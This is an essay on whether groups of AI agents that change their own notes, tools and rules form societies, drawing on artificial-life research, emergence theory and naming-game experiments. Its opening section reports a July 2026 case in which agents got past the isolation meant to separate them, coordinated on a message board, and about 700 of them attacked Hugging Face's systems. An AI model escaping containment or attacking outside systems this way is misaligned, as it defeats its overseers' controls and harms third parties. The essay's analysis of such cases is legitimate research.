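# Self-modifying groups of AI agents as possible civilisations: behaviour and abilities that no designer specified

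## What it means for a group of agents to do something nobody specified

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. Companies and researchers now run agents in groups, sometimes of a thousand or more, whose members can read one another's messages, reuse one another's files and change the tools and rules they work with. Some writers claim that the agents in these groups settle on customs, divide up work and build things that no prompt or designer's plan specified. Some go further and call the groups societies or civilisations.

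In one well-documented case from July 2026, roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents organised themselves on a shared message board. They had got past the restrictions that should have isolated them from one another, and about 700 of them later attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) traced how this group, the July collective, came to use personal mailboxes. On the evening of 9 July one agent made a mailbox on the board and announced it, but no other agent put a message in it. About five hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, ran into trouble because the top level of the board held too many entries. Its reasoning, in the investigators' paraphrase, includes the line "Maybe I'll introduce a new convention".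 It made an inbox and posted a note asking others to leave replies there. A few minutes later it tried to write to another agent's inbox, which did not exist because no other agent had taken up the idea yet. Others did later that day, at least one of them by copying an inbox it had just inspected. The investigators counted about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

Nobody at OpenAI had asked for mailboxes, but inboxes are very common in the text that language models learn from. The agents could have picked up the idea there, which would make the mailboxes less remarkable.

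### Agents, collectives and shared memory

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the software that connects the model to tools, memory and a place to run programs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Gradient Institute, 2026), a study for the Australian government, adds that an agent plans and carries out its own actions towards goals that people set.

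Agents form a collective when they affect one another through messages, shared files or a shared world. Solomon (2026), in *When AI agents interact*, sets the minimum at two agents that interact, communicate or coordinate on connected tasks. But agents can form a collective even if their tasks are unconnected and they don't intend to communicate, for example when one leaves a file in a shared folder.

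Gradient Institute recounts a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent referred to a contact list that did not exist and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it should hold 93 contacts. The rest took the file as evidence that the list had once existed and had recently become corrupted, and the whole group tried to recover it, even though people kept telling them that there had never been a list. Each of the later agents drew a fairly ordinary inference from a file name. The search was the behaviour of the group, and inspecting any one agent beforehand would have been unlikely to reveal it.

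In many collectives, a designer assigns the roles in advance (one agent plans, one writes code, one checks it) and wants to know how well the team performs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with settings where agents receive no roles and the aim is to learn what overall structure emerges from their local interactions. A division of labour counts as the agents' own doing only in the second kind of setting.

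Shared memory matters because a single agent's run is short. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that even a window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) fills up, and that performance degrades well before then. When the run ends, the agent loses everything in the window. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". What an agent has learned survives only if it has written it down where a later agent will look.

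For one agent this is a nuisance that a notes file can mostly fix. It affects a group more, because a record kept outside the agents can outlive all of them, and newcomers can pick up the group's habits by reading it. The agent that started the July message board passed its findings to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and the newcomer then directed hundreds of others. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) proposes such groups as material for artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in artificial systems, and includes this persistence in its definition of them. The agents have a memory that outlasts any single context window, a common stock of tools that they can add to, and the freedom to act without a prompt or to ignore one. They also share a persistent environment, where mistakes can last too, as the contact list shows.

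### Four levels of self-modification

Self-modification covers any change that agents themselves make to their notes, their tools and code, their weights, or the rules and membership of their group. These levels line up closely with a piece of notation from Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, who write an agent system as

Π = (Γ, {ψᵢ}, {Cᵢ}, {Wᵢ}).

For each agent *i*, ψᵢ is the underlying model, Cᵢ its context (prompts and memory) and Wᵢ the tools it can use. Γ is the architecture, which fixes the order of work and who collaborates with whom. A self-evolving strategy is then a function *f* that takes the current system, a record τ of what it has observed and done, and some feedback *r*, and returns a changed system:

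f(Π, τ, r) = Π′.

Gao and colleagues also require that the change come from the system's own experience, that it last, and that the system be able to start some of its learning or exploration itself. They further require that the change aim at better future performance, which is stricter than the usage adopted above because a group can drift into a new rule without anyone aiming to improve anything.

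A change to notes alters what an agent or its successor will read later, as in the July handover of findings. Changes to tools and code last longer, because the next agent can run a program without following the reasoning behind it. In July, many agents wrote scripts for sending and receiving files and shared such tools with the rest. An agent can also change its weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine how it responds. This happens when the agent produces its own practice data, for example by attempting many problems and keeping the successful attempts, and the model is trained further on that data. As a group, agents change who does what, who may join, and which rules hold. The July collective developed messages such as HOLD, which an agent could use to ask the others to leave a shared resource alone, and VETO, which it could use to object to a plan.

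Agents that run for a long time routinely keep written notes, since they can hardly do without them. Agents that can write and run code also routinely make their own tools, although few of those tools change the agent's own machinery. Changes to weights and to group structure are still mostly limited to research systems. Two surveys of related work from late 2026 illustrate the range. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists model, memory, tools and workflow as the main directions of self-evolution. *CoEvolve* (2026) names individual systems, including EvolveMem, which revises how an agent retrieves its memories, and Meta-Team, which revises a team's organisation based on how its work went.

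The "self" in these names can mislead, because in many such systems a person wrote the loop that proposes changes, tests them and keeps the better ones. That person specified that the team structure would change, but not what it would change into. In 2025, Gao and colleagues called fully autonomous self-evolution an aspiration "rather than the current norm". The July collective is interesting partly because its rules changed even though nobody had built such a loop for its message board.

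### Weak and strong emergence

Emergence, in the broad sense, is a pattern of the whole that results from the interactions of the parts and is not written into any one of them. Philosophers divide it into a weak and a strong kind, and the standard illustration is mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three living neighbours. These are the only rules. One arrangement of five living cells, the glider, cycles through four shapes and ends up one cell further along the diagonal, so it seems to crawl across the grid, although the rules do not specify gliders or movement.

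Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. The position of a lone glider is not weakly emergent, because anyone who has watched one four-step cycle can predict that the glider will be 1,000 cells away after 4,000 steps. But apart from special cases, the only way to find out whether a random scatter of living cells will produce a glider within a hundred steps is to run it. The same is true of what happens to the R pentomino, another five-cell pattern, which changes irregularly for 1,103 steps before it settles down.

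For Bedau, even an ideal calculator with unlimited speed would have to go through the steps, because no shorter derivation exists. Regularities can still emerge. For example, one can run many random grids, measure how often gliders appear, and state that frequency as a small statistical law.

Strong emergence is a much stricter condition. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) defines a phenomenon as strongly emergent when truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. Gliders do not qualify, since everything they do follows from the rule and the starting position. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. Bedau finds the notion "uncomfortably like magic" and sees little use for it in science. (The two also use "weak" differently. For Chalmers, a weakly emergent phenomenon is one that is unexpected given the low-level principles,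 so whether it qualifies depends on the observer.) The behaviour of AI collectives gives no reason to invoke strong emergence. Every message in the July collective came from a model running on a computer, and an exact rerun with the same inputs and random choices would in principle produce it again.

Weak emergence, on the other hand, occurs in nearly all complex systems, according to Bedau, so displaying it does not by itself make a collective impressive. Some group patterns do not meet even that standard. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. They then questioned single agents, 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of contacts sharing, and fed the resulting probabilities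 into an existing theory of how behaviour spreads on networks. The theory predicted the typical size of the cascades and the fraction of initial spreaders at which they took off, with small deviations for some posts.

The measurement had to include how many contacts an agent had. An agent passed on a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts did. Once the measurement included this, the average outcome could be calculated without running the group. These agents had no memory and could answer only yes or no. Agents that rewrite their notes and tools as they go would change the responses that had been measured, so the method probably would not carry over to them unchanged.

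### Four senses of "unspecified"

Emergence concerns how a pattern relates to the parts, but claims about agents are usually about how it relates to the designers, which is an older puzzle. Channon and Damper (2000), in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, discuss it as the question of how a device can outperform its designer's specifications. One of their examples is a 1987 experiment by Sannier and Goodman, in which simple evolving programs moved about a grid and ate food from two farm areas with opposite seasons. The set-up rewarded eating and contained nothing about migration, yet two ways of life arose. "Farmers" stayed in one area, and "nomads" moved between the two to catch each farm's summer. When the experimenters separated the groups, the farmers could manage alone but the nomads could not, because a farm that nobody tended between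 their visits yielded less.

Those programs had no store of human writing to draw on. Language models do, and so a behaviour of theirs can be unspecified in at least four senses that come apart:

1. It was not in the instructions.
2. Training did not reward it.
3. The agents did not copy it from their training data.
4. One agent could not have achieved it given the same time and resources.

Suppose someone puts twenty agents in a shared folder and tells them only to translate a set of manuals by evening. An hour later the folder contains minutes of a meeting in which the agents elected a chair, agreed to decide by majority vote and set up a subcommittee on terminology. No instruction mentioned any of this, so the behaviour is unspecified in the first sense. But the model learned from text with many descriptions of committees, and a model that continues text in familiar ways might well produce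 one whether or not the work called for it. A single agent asked to write a story about twenty translators would probably have described much the same arrangement. The committee is therefore not unspecified in the third sense. "Nobody told them to" is a weak claim, because it can be true even if the agents were reciting something they had learned.

The first sense can be checked just by reading the prompts, but the others are harder to check. Usually only the developer can find out whether training rewarded a behaviour. To rule out copying, an experimenter needs a behaviour with no obvious example in human writing, or a choice so arbitrary that the training data could not determine it. A claim about what one agent could not do needs a control run that gives one agent the whole group's budget. Such runs are expensive, and people often skip them.

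The July mailboxes only partly meet these standards. Nobody's instructions mentioned them. Whether training rewarded them is open, since Wijk and colleagues report a researcher's remark that training had in some cases taught the agents to collaborate, but did not have the scope to investigate it. The idea of an inbox, including the name, came from human practice, although the timing and spread of the custom had to come from the agents' dealings with one another. Whether a single agent could have done the same is hardly a question for a mailbox, but it is for the group's larger projects. The investigators judged that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached the same milestones alone. This is an informed judgement from the record, and no control run was done to test it.

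Copying from training data is likely to be the main difficulty in most cases. Najarro and colleagues are enthusiastic about agent collectives, but they still hold that agents draw on what the models learned in training when they form norms and divide into roles. On that view, evidence that a group did something nobody specified has to show what the agents' interaction added to that training.

### "Society" and "civilisation"

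People in this field use both "society" and "civilisation" loosely. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1986 of "societies" of mindless processes that together make up a single mind. In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, an essay on the July events. Ananthaswamy notes that it drew much of the anger over humanlike descriptions of the agents.

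For working purposes, a society is a collective with conventions and institutions that newcomers learn and that persist as members come and go. A convention is one of several workable ways of doing something, which members follow because others do. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that members expect one another to keep. A civilisation is a society that also has cumulative culture, which means its members pass on knowledge and improve it over generations until the society knows more than any one member could have worked out alone. For agents, a generation is a set of runs that begins after an earlier set has ended and inherits only what the earlier agents left behind or what training carried over.

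## Theory and artificial life: can self-changing populations keep producing new things?

A civilisation needs members who keep improving what they inherit. Researchers in artificial life have spent decades trying to get populations of programs to do this. These programs are far simpler than language models, but they have no human writing to copy.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Factories normally make things simpler than themselves. Von Neumann's design has a constructor, which builds whatever machine a description specifies, and a copier, which duplicates the description without interpreting it. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the new description into the new machine. Given a description of all these parts, the machine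 builds a copy of itself that contains the same description.

The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as a text to copy. This avoids a regress, because a description that had to contain a full description of itself would never end. It also allows growth, because if someone adds a device to the description, the offspring will have the device and pass it on. Offspring also inherit accidental changes to the description, and pass them on if they can still reproduce.

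Von Neumann designed his self-reproducing machine on a grid of cells like the Game of Life's, but with 29 possible states per cell instead of two. Arthur Burks completed the work and published it in 1966. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that in automata of this style, the rule for each cell is fairly simple and general, and the constructor is an arrangement of cells. Von Neumann had shown that a machine can reproduce and pass on changes, but finding out whether those changes would add up to anything new required running a population.

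### Tierra's parasites

Tom Ray, an evolutionary biologist, did so around 1990 with Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory held self-copying programs. The programs competed for processor time and space. They could not escape, as the catalogue of the arts festival Ars Electronica explains, because they ran only on this virtual machine. Ray wrote the first program by hand. It worked like this:

1. It searched memory for the markers at its own beginning and end, and worked out its length from their positions.
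2. It requested a free block of memory of that length.
3. It called its copying routine, which copied the program into the block one instruction at a time.
4. It released the copy as an independent program and went back to step 2.

According to Ray (1995), 48 of the program's 80 instructions did nothing when executed and served as markers, in groups of four. A Tierra program jumps to the nearest place in memory that carries the right marker, rather than to a numbered address, and that place may be inside another program.

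The system flipped bits in memory at random and occasionally made instructions misfire, so some copies differed from their parents. When memory filled up, it deleted the oldest programs, and programs that caused errors were deleted sooner. A program could write only to its own block, but it could read and run instructions anywhere.

Parasites soon appeared. These programs had lost almost half their code, including the copying routine, and reproduced almost twice as fast by running a neighbour's. Channon and Damper show how a single flipped bit can create one. The marker at the start of the copying routine differs by one bit from the marker at the end of the program. If that bit flips, the program finds its "end" partway along and copies only the code before it. When it then calls the copying routine, the search finds no match in its own code and continues outwards to a neighbour's.

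Parasites could not displace the hosts they depended on, so the two populations rose and fell in cycles, as predators and prey do. Then some hosts became immune. Another one-bit change made a host measure itself again after every copy. A parasite that borrowed this host's routine got one copy of itself, and after that its processor time went into copying the host. Ray also reported programs that cooperated in copying themselves, and cheats that took advantage of them.

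Ray had written none of this, but the design made parasitism easy to evolve because programs could run one another's code and the markers were only four bits long. Channon and Damper point out that flipping two bits is enough to reproduce Tierra's most impressive ecological results.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra began with a working replicator, but the main experiment in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. The system repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result for a limited time, then cut it in half and returned both halves to the soup. Instructions and data shared the same string, so a running program could overwrite itself or its partner. The experimenters set no goal for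 the programs and did not score them.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected this by measuring "high-order entropy", roughly how varied the individual bytes are minus how much space each byte takes up after compression. Random noise scores about zero because its varied bytes do not compress, while a soup full of copies of one program scores high because its bytes are varied but compress to very little.

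Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly from programs modifying themselves and one another. Replicators had taken over only 3 of 1,000 runs after 128 rounds, which suggests that lucky starting strings were not the explanation. Random mutation was not necessary either, since about half the runs without it still ended in a takeover.

Two years later, members of the same Google team largely withdrew that explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had built a detector that tests whether a single program copies itself, so they could separate a replicator's first appearance from its takeover. The interacting soup went through about 5 million programs on average before the first replicator appeared. The researchers compared this with programs that never met and whose bytes changed at random, and tried several ways of choosing the new bytes:

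| How new bytes are chosen | Programs tested if every byte changes each time | Programs tested if 1 byte in 100 changes per step |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 values equally likely | 29 million | 440 million |
| In the proportions the interacting soup wrote | 1.7 million | 19 million |
| Half instructions, half other values | 450,000 | 4.1 million |
| The same, with the value 64 counted as an instruction | 94,000 | 990,000 |

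The value 64 helps because it is the length of a program, which makes it easier to aim a copy at the start of the neighbouring program.

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison, because interaction changed only about 1 or 2 bytes in 100 until a takeover began. In that column, random change beats interaction only with the last two recipes, which the researchers designed by hand. The result still counts against the idea that interaction is unusually good at producing replicators. Interaction is necessary for spreading them, because programs that never interact cannot overwrite one another. When Knierim and colleagues blocked interactions that built up long chains of copied pieces, replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

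Studies of agents can run into the same confusion. A custom becomes easy to see once many agents follow it, so observers may credit the group with inventing it. In July, individual agents invented the mailbox on two occasions, and the group then spread it.

### Why such systems level off

By 2000, according to Channon and Damper, several years had passed without reports of anything new emerging in Tierra. Successors such as Avida and Cosmos had not done much better. Channon and Damper blame the fact that program code is brittle, since changing one bit of a working program almost always breaks it.

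A result by Kauffman and Levin covers the extreme case, where a changed program's fitness is unrelated to the original's. Each improvement then halves the expected number of better variants within reach, so the next one takes about twice as long to find. If the first takes a day, the tenth takes about 512 days.

Tierra avoided this for a while because its markers were so short that random flips could turn one into another. A more complex program would need more markers, which would have to be longer, so random flips would rarely produce a match. Most of the gains in efficiency came from repeating or deleting code. The shortest self-sufficient replicator was about a quarter of the original's length and needed only three essential mutations besides deletions. Channon and Damper acknowledge that there may be other reasons for the stall, including researchers' failure to recognise later novelties.

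Replicators did not arise in every language tested. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, and a modified version of it. The shortest replicator they could write took 60 bytes in SUBLEQ and 25 in the modified version. Replicators planted by hand often took over the soup in both versions, but none arose from random code in billions of executions.

Channon and Damper tried evolving neural networks instead, since these usually keep working after a small change. *The Evolutionary Emergence of Socially Intelligent Agents* describes the resulting world, Geb, a grid of 20 by 20 squares whose creatures could turn, move, fight and reproduce. In every run, the first species to dominate turned in circles while fighting and mating, and its members kept one another active through the signals they gave off. Then "rebels" evolved, which could turn to face one of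 these creatures and hold their direction while attacking. Counts of births and killings suggested that more species followed, but by then the researchers could not work out what the creatures were doing or whether anything new was still emerging.

### Defining and measuring open-endedness

Geb's creators needed a way to tell continuing novelty from mere change. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it relative to an observer. A system produces a series of artifacts, which can be anything from programs to aircraft designs. The observer studies the first *t* of them and tries to predict a later one, number *T*. Write ℓ(t, T) for the prediction error and E for its average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

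- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come.
- **Learnability:** for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the series makes any given later artifact easier to predict.

Suppose an observer who has seen t artifacts predicts the T-th with an error of 1 − t/T. This satisfies both conditions. After seeing 10 artifacts, the observer has an error of 0.5 on the 20th and 0.9 on the 100th. After seeing 50, the observer's error on the 100th falls to 0.5.

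A television that shows random static fails the novelty test, because once the observer has learned the static's distribution, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary kind of static, the observer keeps seeing something new, but the television fails the learnability test because past channels don't help the observer predict what the next will be like.

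Whether a system is open-ended can depend on who observes it and for how long. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from them, or for an alien that already knows everything about flight. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent that learned from increasingly demanding tasks in a simulated world. AdA kept developing new abilities for about a month of training, but then the novelty began to level off because the variety of tasks and the size of AdA's neural network were limited.

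Measuring open-endedness this way means training a predictor on the early part of a record, testing it on later parts, and repeating this with more of the record. For the July message board, one could train on the first day's messages and see whether the error grows from one day to the next, and whether adding the second day's messages to the training data reduces it. The error measure has to be fixed in advance, or the observer could make almost any system look open-ended. Even then, five days of messages could show only that the board was open-ended for five days. The definition also sets no minimum pace. In the made-up example, the error can never exceed 1, so its increases eventually become tiny, but the system still counts as open-ended.

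Mark Bedau and colleagues took another approach in the 1990s. They measured how long each new variant persists in a population, then compared the results with a "shadow" population in which births and deaths occur at the same times but parents are chosen at random. Variants that last much longer than those in the shadow are probably useful. High-order entropy is less suited to this purpose, because it can stay high in a soup full of copies of a single program.

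### The Price equation

A population can change because some members leave more successors than others, or because successors differ from the members they came from. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates the two:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here *z* is a measurable trait, such as the share of tasks an agent completes, *w* is the number of copies the agent leaves, and w̄ is the average of *w*. Δz is the difference in the trait between an agent and its copies. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies, so the first term measures selection. The second term measures change during copying, including any caused by self-modification.

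Three agents have traits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.5. The first two leave one copy each and the third leaves two, so the average number of copies, w̄, is 4/3. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, or 2.3/3 − (4/3 × 0.5) = 0.1. Dividing this by w̄ gives a change in the average trait of 0.075. Counting the successors directly gives the same result, since their traits of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 average 0.575.

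Now suppose that each agent also improves its notes or tools and so passes on a trait 0.1 higher than its own. The second term is then 0.1, and the mean rises from 0.5 to 0.675. An improvement raises the mean more when the agent that makes it leaves more copies. The second term would be 0.05 if only the agent at 0.8 improved by 0.1, and 0.025 if only the agent at 0.2 did.

In Tierra, changes during copying were random and mostly harmful, so lasting progress depended on selection. The second term can be large and positive when a language model writes the changes, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code. This term can also move a population in a direction that no one selected for.

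Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had agents play a game in which they could give resources to one another. After each round, the richer half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. Over ten generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, those based on GPT-4o became less cooperative, and those based on Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable increase. Selection might explain the increase for Claude, but the model might also write a slightly more generous strategy each time it reads an old one, regardless of which agents survived.

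*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge their experiment could not separate the effects of selection from those of copying. The market study therefore adds a neutral condition, without selection. The first term of the Price equation, which measures selection, then averages zero, so any steady trend that remains must come from copying.

However, the equation only tracks changes in the average of a trait that someone chose beforehand. That average can rise for a long time without the population producing anything new.

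### Could one simulated civilisation seed the next?

In 2026 Mark E. Mala proposed a loop that would produce new forms of organisation indefinitely. A team of agents is asked to start a simulated civilisation. As the civilisation runs, it develops ways of organising itself, and these become the starting configurations of new teams, which start civilisations of their own. Mala calls this recursive emergence and holds that no intelligence directs the succession. Mala expects the improvement to be "structural" and each generation to be "exponentially vaster than the previous".

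In the abstract, Mala says that the paper demonstrates a primitive version, but doesn't give the number of generations or compare later generations with earlier ones. In another paper, Mala reports a run in which 12 agents produced 60 lasting structures, 12 innovations and a system of self-governance that all the agents adopted. These results come from a single civilisation, so they don't show what happens when its organisation becomes the starting point of another.

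One generation's output can become the next one's input without getting better. We can apply the Price equation to a population of whole civilisations, with *z* as the quality of each one's organisation. If every civilisation seeds the same number of successors, the selection term is zero, so any improvement has to come from changes within each civilisation and during the handover to its successors. Those changes need not be positive on average. For example, if a civilisation hands over a summary of how it organised itself, the summary may well leave out whatever made it work.

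If civilisations instead seed as many successors as their resources allow, as Mala expects, selection acts on them again, but it favours the civilisations that seed the most, and these may not be the best organised. This kind of selection produced Tierra's parasites, which did well by shedding half their code.

Mala has a reasonable argument that language-model agents can get past the point where earlier artificial life levelled off, because their changes are not random and so the brittleness of code matters much less. Hughes and colleagues likewise suggest that language models can produce sensible variations and judge which ones are interesting. But a loop that keeps the same model and simulated world still faces the limits that stopped AdA, so later civilisations would need new problems to solve or better models.

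In the experiments closest to the proposal, someone still directs how the society changes from one version to the next. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), a simulated society runs under a set of rules, a language model outside the society revises the rules based on the results, and the society runs again, for 30 rounds. The researchers chose the score that the rules had to raise. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) gives two factions separate rules and revises each set in response to the other, so each faction faces a changing opponent, as Tierra's hosts and parasites did. The experimenters still decide how the factions are scored. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules evolved by an outside search with rules that the agents themselves propose, debate and vote on. Even there, the question in the voting prompt is whether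 an amendment will "improve society stability and cooperation".

A proper test of Mala's loop would run many lines of civilisations with the same model and budget. In some lines, each civilisation would inherit its predecessor's organisation, and in others it would start again from the original configuration. Researchers would test each generation on tasks chosen beforehand and kept out of the civilisations, to see whether later generations are better organised. If the lines that inherit do no better than those that restart, passing on the organisation adds nothing to what the model can produce from scratch.

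## Controlled experiments: do conventions arise from interaction or from training data?

Agents that develop a convention may be repeating one from their models' training data, whereas Tierra's programs had no descriptions of parasites to imitate. Experimenters can investigate this more easily in a simple game than on an open message board, because they control what each agent sees and can run the same game many times.

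### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play the naming game, in which players meet in pairs and try to pick the same name (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). The main experiment had 24 agents and ten names, each a single letter. At every step, the program drew two agents at random and asked each for a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see only its own last five interactions, including its partners' choices and the points. The program shuffled the list of letters each time so that no letter would benefit from always coming first.

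In the prompt, the researchers described a game between Player 1 and Player 2 and asked which letter Player 1 should pick. They did not tell the agents that they belonged to a group or that their partners kept changing, and the agents earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

The groups still agreed on a name. At first several letters were about equally common, but then one quickly spread until every agent used it. Groups based on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached this point by round 15, where each round covers many pairings across the group. Groups based on Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents also settled on a single name about as quickly, and so did groups with 26 names to choose from.

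This kind of agreement does not require a language model. In a 2006 mathematical version of the game, each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker picks a word from its list. If the listener also has that word, both agents delete every other word from their lists. If not, the listener adds it. Agents that follow these rules also converge on one word, and their success rate over time closely resembles that of the language models.

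### A preference that shows only after agents have met

All ten letters would have worked equally well, but some won more often than others. In groups based on Llama 2 and Claude, this happened even though single agents with an empty memory had shown no significant preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, and they traced its origin in a version with only two letters, Q and M. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1:

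| What the agent remembers | Chance that it chooses M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| Played Q, partner played Q | 0.3% |
| Played M, partner played M | 99% |
| Played Q, partner played M | 95% |
| Played M, partner played Q | 0.5% |
| Played Q against M, then M against Q | 55% |
| Played M against Q, then Q against M | 85% |

After one interaction, the agent nearly always kept its letter if it had matched its partner's and otherwise switched to its partner's letter, which favours neither letter overall. The preference for M appeared after two failures. The last two rows are mirror images, so an agent that treated the letters alike would choose M 55% of the time in one case and Q 55% of the time in the other, but this agent chose M more often than Q in both. Averaged over the eight most likely memories of two interactions, the chance of choosing M was 56%. Each agent that plays M makes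 its partners more likely to play M later, so the preference grows during the game.

Single agents therefore did have the preference, but testing them with an empty memory could not reveal it. As in Baumann and Starnini's simulations, predicting the group's behaviour requires testing single agents in enough different situations.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, applied this idea systematically. With two words and five remembered interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory, then simulated groups using these probabilities alone. The simulations closely matched games between actual language models. For very large groups, they used an equation instead:

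dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting an agent in state *j*. The first term represents agents that leave state *k* when they interact, and the double sum represents those that enter it.

Interaction strengthened some of the single agents' preferences and reversed others. Single agents based on Llama 3.1 preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay" more often. Chance also mattered less as groups grew. When groups based on GPT-4o had to choose between "White" and "African", the smallest groups settled on "African" in 63% of runs and the largest did so in every run. The group size above which the outcome was certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. A few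 large Llama groups never agreed, but when a group above the threshold size did agree, the model and the available words determined which word won.

### Overturning an established name

A convention should persist because others follow it, and give way if enough of them stop. To test this, Flint Ashery and colleagues started with groups in which every agent remembered only successful rounds with the same letter. They then added committed agents, which always played the other letter.

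If there were too few committed agents, the group ended up in a mixed state. Above a critical share, everyone switched. Experiments with people have put this share at about 25%, but for the language models it ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%. Groups needed more committed agents to abandon the letter they tended to choose from scratch than to abandon the other letter. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the other letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

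### The data-leakage objection

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may have known the result beforehand. They gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked each one ten times whether it resembled anything in social science, what to do after a successful round, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Their answers about how the game would end were less reliable, although many correctly predicted that the players would settle on one option. An agent that knows all this could reproduce a result it already knows, and its choices would look the same as those of an agent that worked out a convention with others.

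Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code makes agents keep only the name that most recently matched, so it is trivial that they go on using it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend this rule in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* as a standard part of the naming game. They add that the rule works only within pairs, and that a group does not agree if each pair settles on its own name. But the mathematical agents also reach group-wide agreement under such a rule, so we can learn little about language models from agreement alone.

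The reply is stronger against the claim that the models were recalling known results. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, they always answered one player. GPT-4.1 had predicted that rational players would "lock in" to their first successful choice. In a group, this would leave different pairs stuck on different names, but that did not happen. If the agents had been acting out a story in which the convention persists, they should also have ignored the committed minorities, but they did not. Nothing in the literature on coordination games implies that M should beat Q, or that different models should favour different letters.

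These arguments make it unlikely that the agents were following a script for the whole game, but training may still have supplied the habit of repeating what worked and copying a partner after a failure. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept this possibility and do not see it as a problem, because repeating a successful choice is a natural inference from the rewards anyway. On this view, training and the rewards explain how each agent responds to its partner, and interaction turns these responses into a shared name. In a small group, chance also affects which name the agents settle on.

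Barrie and Törnberg would be more convinced by a game that no model could have seen before, or by strict control over the training data. They argue that disguising the options is not enough, because a model can still recognise the structure of the game. This argument weakens one of the original study's precautions, which was to repeat the experiment with random six-character strings in place of letters. In that version, groups still reached agreement and still favoured some strings over others.

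Researchers could settle most of the dispute by controlling the training data. They would train two models on the same text, but remove everything about coordination games and the origins of conventions from one model's copy. Groups of agents based on each model would then play the naming game in two conditions. In one, agents would play with each other as usual. In the other, each agent would see partners' choices taken from unrelated games, so its own choices could not influence anyone.

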